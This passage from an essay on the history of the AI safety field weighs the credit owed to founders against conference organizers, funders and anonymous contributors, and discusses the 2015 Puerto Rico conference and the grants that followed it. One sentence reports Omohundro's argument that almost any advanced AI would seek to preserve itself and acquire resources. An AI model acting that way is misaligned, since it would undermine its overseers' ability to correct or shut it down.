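| Money for research afterward | Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy |

The Cambridge center's director at the time was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former administrator at the Future of Humanity Institute.

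After the conference, the Future of Life Institute ran a research grant competition. About 300 teams applied, and 37 shared roughly $7 million. Most of the money came from Musk. Open Philanthropy added about $1.19 million, which was all it gave to technical safety research that year, according to the July 2026 database. Dewey later joined Open Philanthropy and investigated grants there.

These additions explain how a few days of conversation turned into research. Musk had publicly warned about AI in 2014, so the conference probably didn't have to persuade him of the danger. He needed something to fund. The people in the lower half of the table gave him a list of problems and a way of choosing who should work on them. Without both, he might have given his $10 million to one or two organizations he already knew, or not donated it at all.

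The fuller version also helps explain why Open Philanthropy entered the field. Its small contribution in 2015 came a year before it made AI safety a focus area and began giving much more. The guest-list version ends with Musk's donation, although Open Philanthropy later became the more important funder.

The famous guests drew other leading researchers. An invitation from Young or Mallah alone would have carried less weight than one from Tegmark or Russell, and the open letter attracted attention because of who signed it. A history that left out the guests would be no better than one that left out the organizers.

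Both versions leave some things unclear. The organizers kept reporters out, and participants agreed not to repeat others' remarks without permission. These rules probably made people more candid, but they also make it hard to find out who changed whose mind. The list of local organizers gives seven names but doesn't show which of them handled the hotel arrangements in December.

The case of the organizers Kramár and Mallah shows how quickly credit shrinks. The research document's acknowledgments credit them with "major input", but its listed authors are Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. Navaie cites the document as one of the texts that defined alignment and, following the normal rules of citation, names only those three.

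### Were the founders harder to replace?

A defender of founder-centered history can accept every name in the table and still argue that Bostrom and Yudkowsky would have been the hardest people to replace, because someone else could have organized a conference but perhaps nobody else would have worked out why one was needed.

Timelines Wiki contains much evidence against this. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than people would be the last invention we needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. In a 1979 book by Pamela McCorduck, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the difficulty of matching such machines' goals to human ones. The American judge Richard Posner discussed the risk at length in 2004, and MIRI itself later judged that he had apparently reached his views independently of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In 2008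 Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself and acquire resources, an idea Bostrom later defended as part of his own theory.

Other people besides Yudkowsky and Bostrom had several of the main ideas, some of them decades earlier. But Good, Fredkin and Posner didn't build a field around theirs. Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote for years, attracted followers, and started institutes where those followers could work. This is a strong argument for their importance, but it rests as much on the field they built as on their ideas. Neither could build it alone, since Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't run an organization and Bostrom's institute relied on administrators whose work he later called heroic.

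A person can also be hard to replace without being responsible for most of what happened. Suppose that losing one founder would have delayed the field by five years, and losing one organizer by a month. Sixty organizers would then matter as much as the founder, provided that the delays add up. They might not, because a few remaining organizers could cover for a missing one, or they could compound, if a missed conference meant that a donor never turned up. Nobody has good enough figures to settle this, but comparing the founder with one organizer at a time will always make organizers look unimportant.

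Ahmed's study offers some support for the idea that founders have lasting influence. If newcomers have to pass through institutions that early members shaped, the early members' choices can last for decades. SusanC, a reader of Ahmed's post, predicted instead that as AI risks came to seem closer, people from areas such as computer security would join, outnumber the early members and change the community's character. Later evidence partly supports this prediction. By 2025, safety research had grown to 6.4% of papers at leading AI conferences, and few of those papers were mainly about the loss of control that had worried the founders. Grants and training programs may have changed less, since many of the people who run them joined the field early.

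The founder-centered approach also becomes harder to use as the field grows. The July 2026 database lists 24 organizations founded in 2024, many with one to five people. A history of that year built around founders would need at least two dozen main characters, which would make it a collective history.

### When a list of names explains nothing

Adding names to a history doesn't necessarily make it better. The July 2026 database has 129 actors, but its author cautions that the events don't show why anything happened, and that the causal story is a separate interpretation open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report* has 92 authors, but the list of their names doesn't show who decided what the report should cover.

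One way around this is to keep a name only if the story would be incomplete without it. An account of the Puerto Rico conference needs Tallinn, who paid for it, and Kramár and Mallah, who worked on the research document that turned Musk's interest into grants. Applied fairly, the test removes famous names as well as obscure ones, so the account can leave out most of the guests, including some very distinguished ones who only listened.

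Its weakness is that it depends on knowing what people did. Young's name is on the list of organizers, but the list doesn't describe her work, so a strict historian would have to drop her even though she might have been indispensable. Dropping people for this reason treats a gap in the archive as a sign that they did little. A historian can instead describe the task in the main text, explain that seven people shared it, and put their names in a table or an appendix. That stays within the evidence and leaves the names where a later researcher with access to somebody's old email might find them.

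Lists are also useful for purposes other than explaining why AI safety grew. Someone who wanted to interview people from 2002, for example, could start with the gatekeepers' names on Timelines Wiki.

### People who would rather not be named

Some contributors don't want historians to find them. The Kenyan labelers who spoke to TIME feared for their livelihoods, and some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders agreed to serve only because they could stay anonymous. A student who volunteered for the Singularity Institute in 2003 may now work in government and simply not want to explain transhumanism to colleagues.

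Someone who posted to a mailing list at 19 did not agree to appear in a history at 45. A historian may quote the posts because the archive is public, but collecting scattered posts under a real name can expose a person in a way the original posts did not. Asking first is the obvious solution when the person is alive and easy to reach, but it gives people a chance to hide unflattering facts. It therefore suits volunteers and junior staff better than executives or program officers, whose decisions affected other people's careers.

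When someone refuses to be named, a historian can still describe their work, as TIME did for the labelers in its report. A historian could do the same for an office manager or a student organizer, and leave the name in a closed file with instructions about when to open it.
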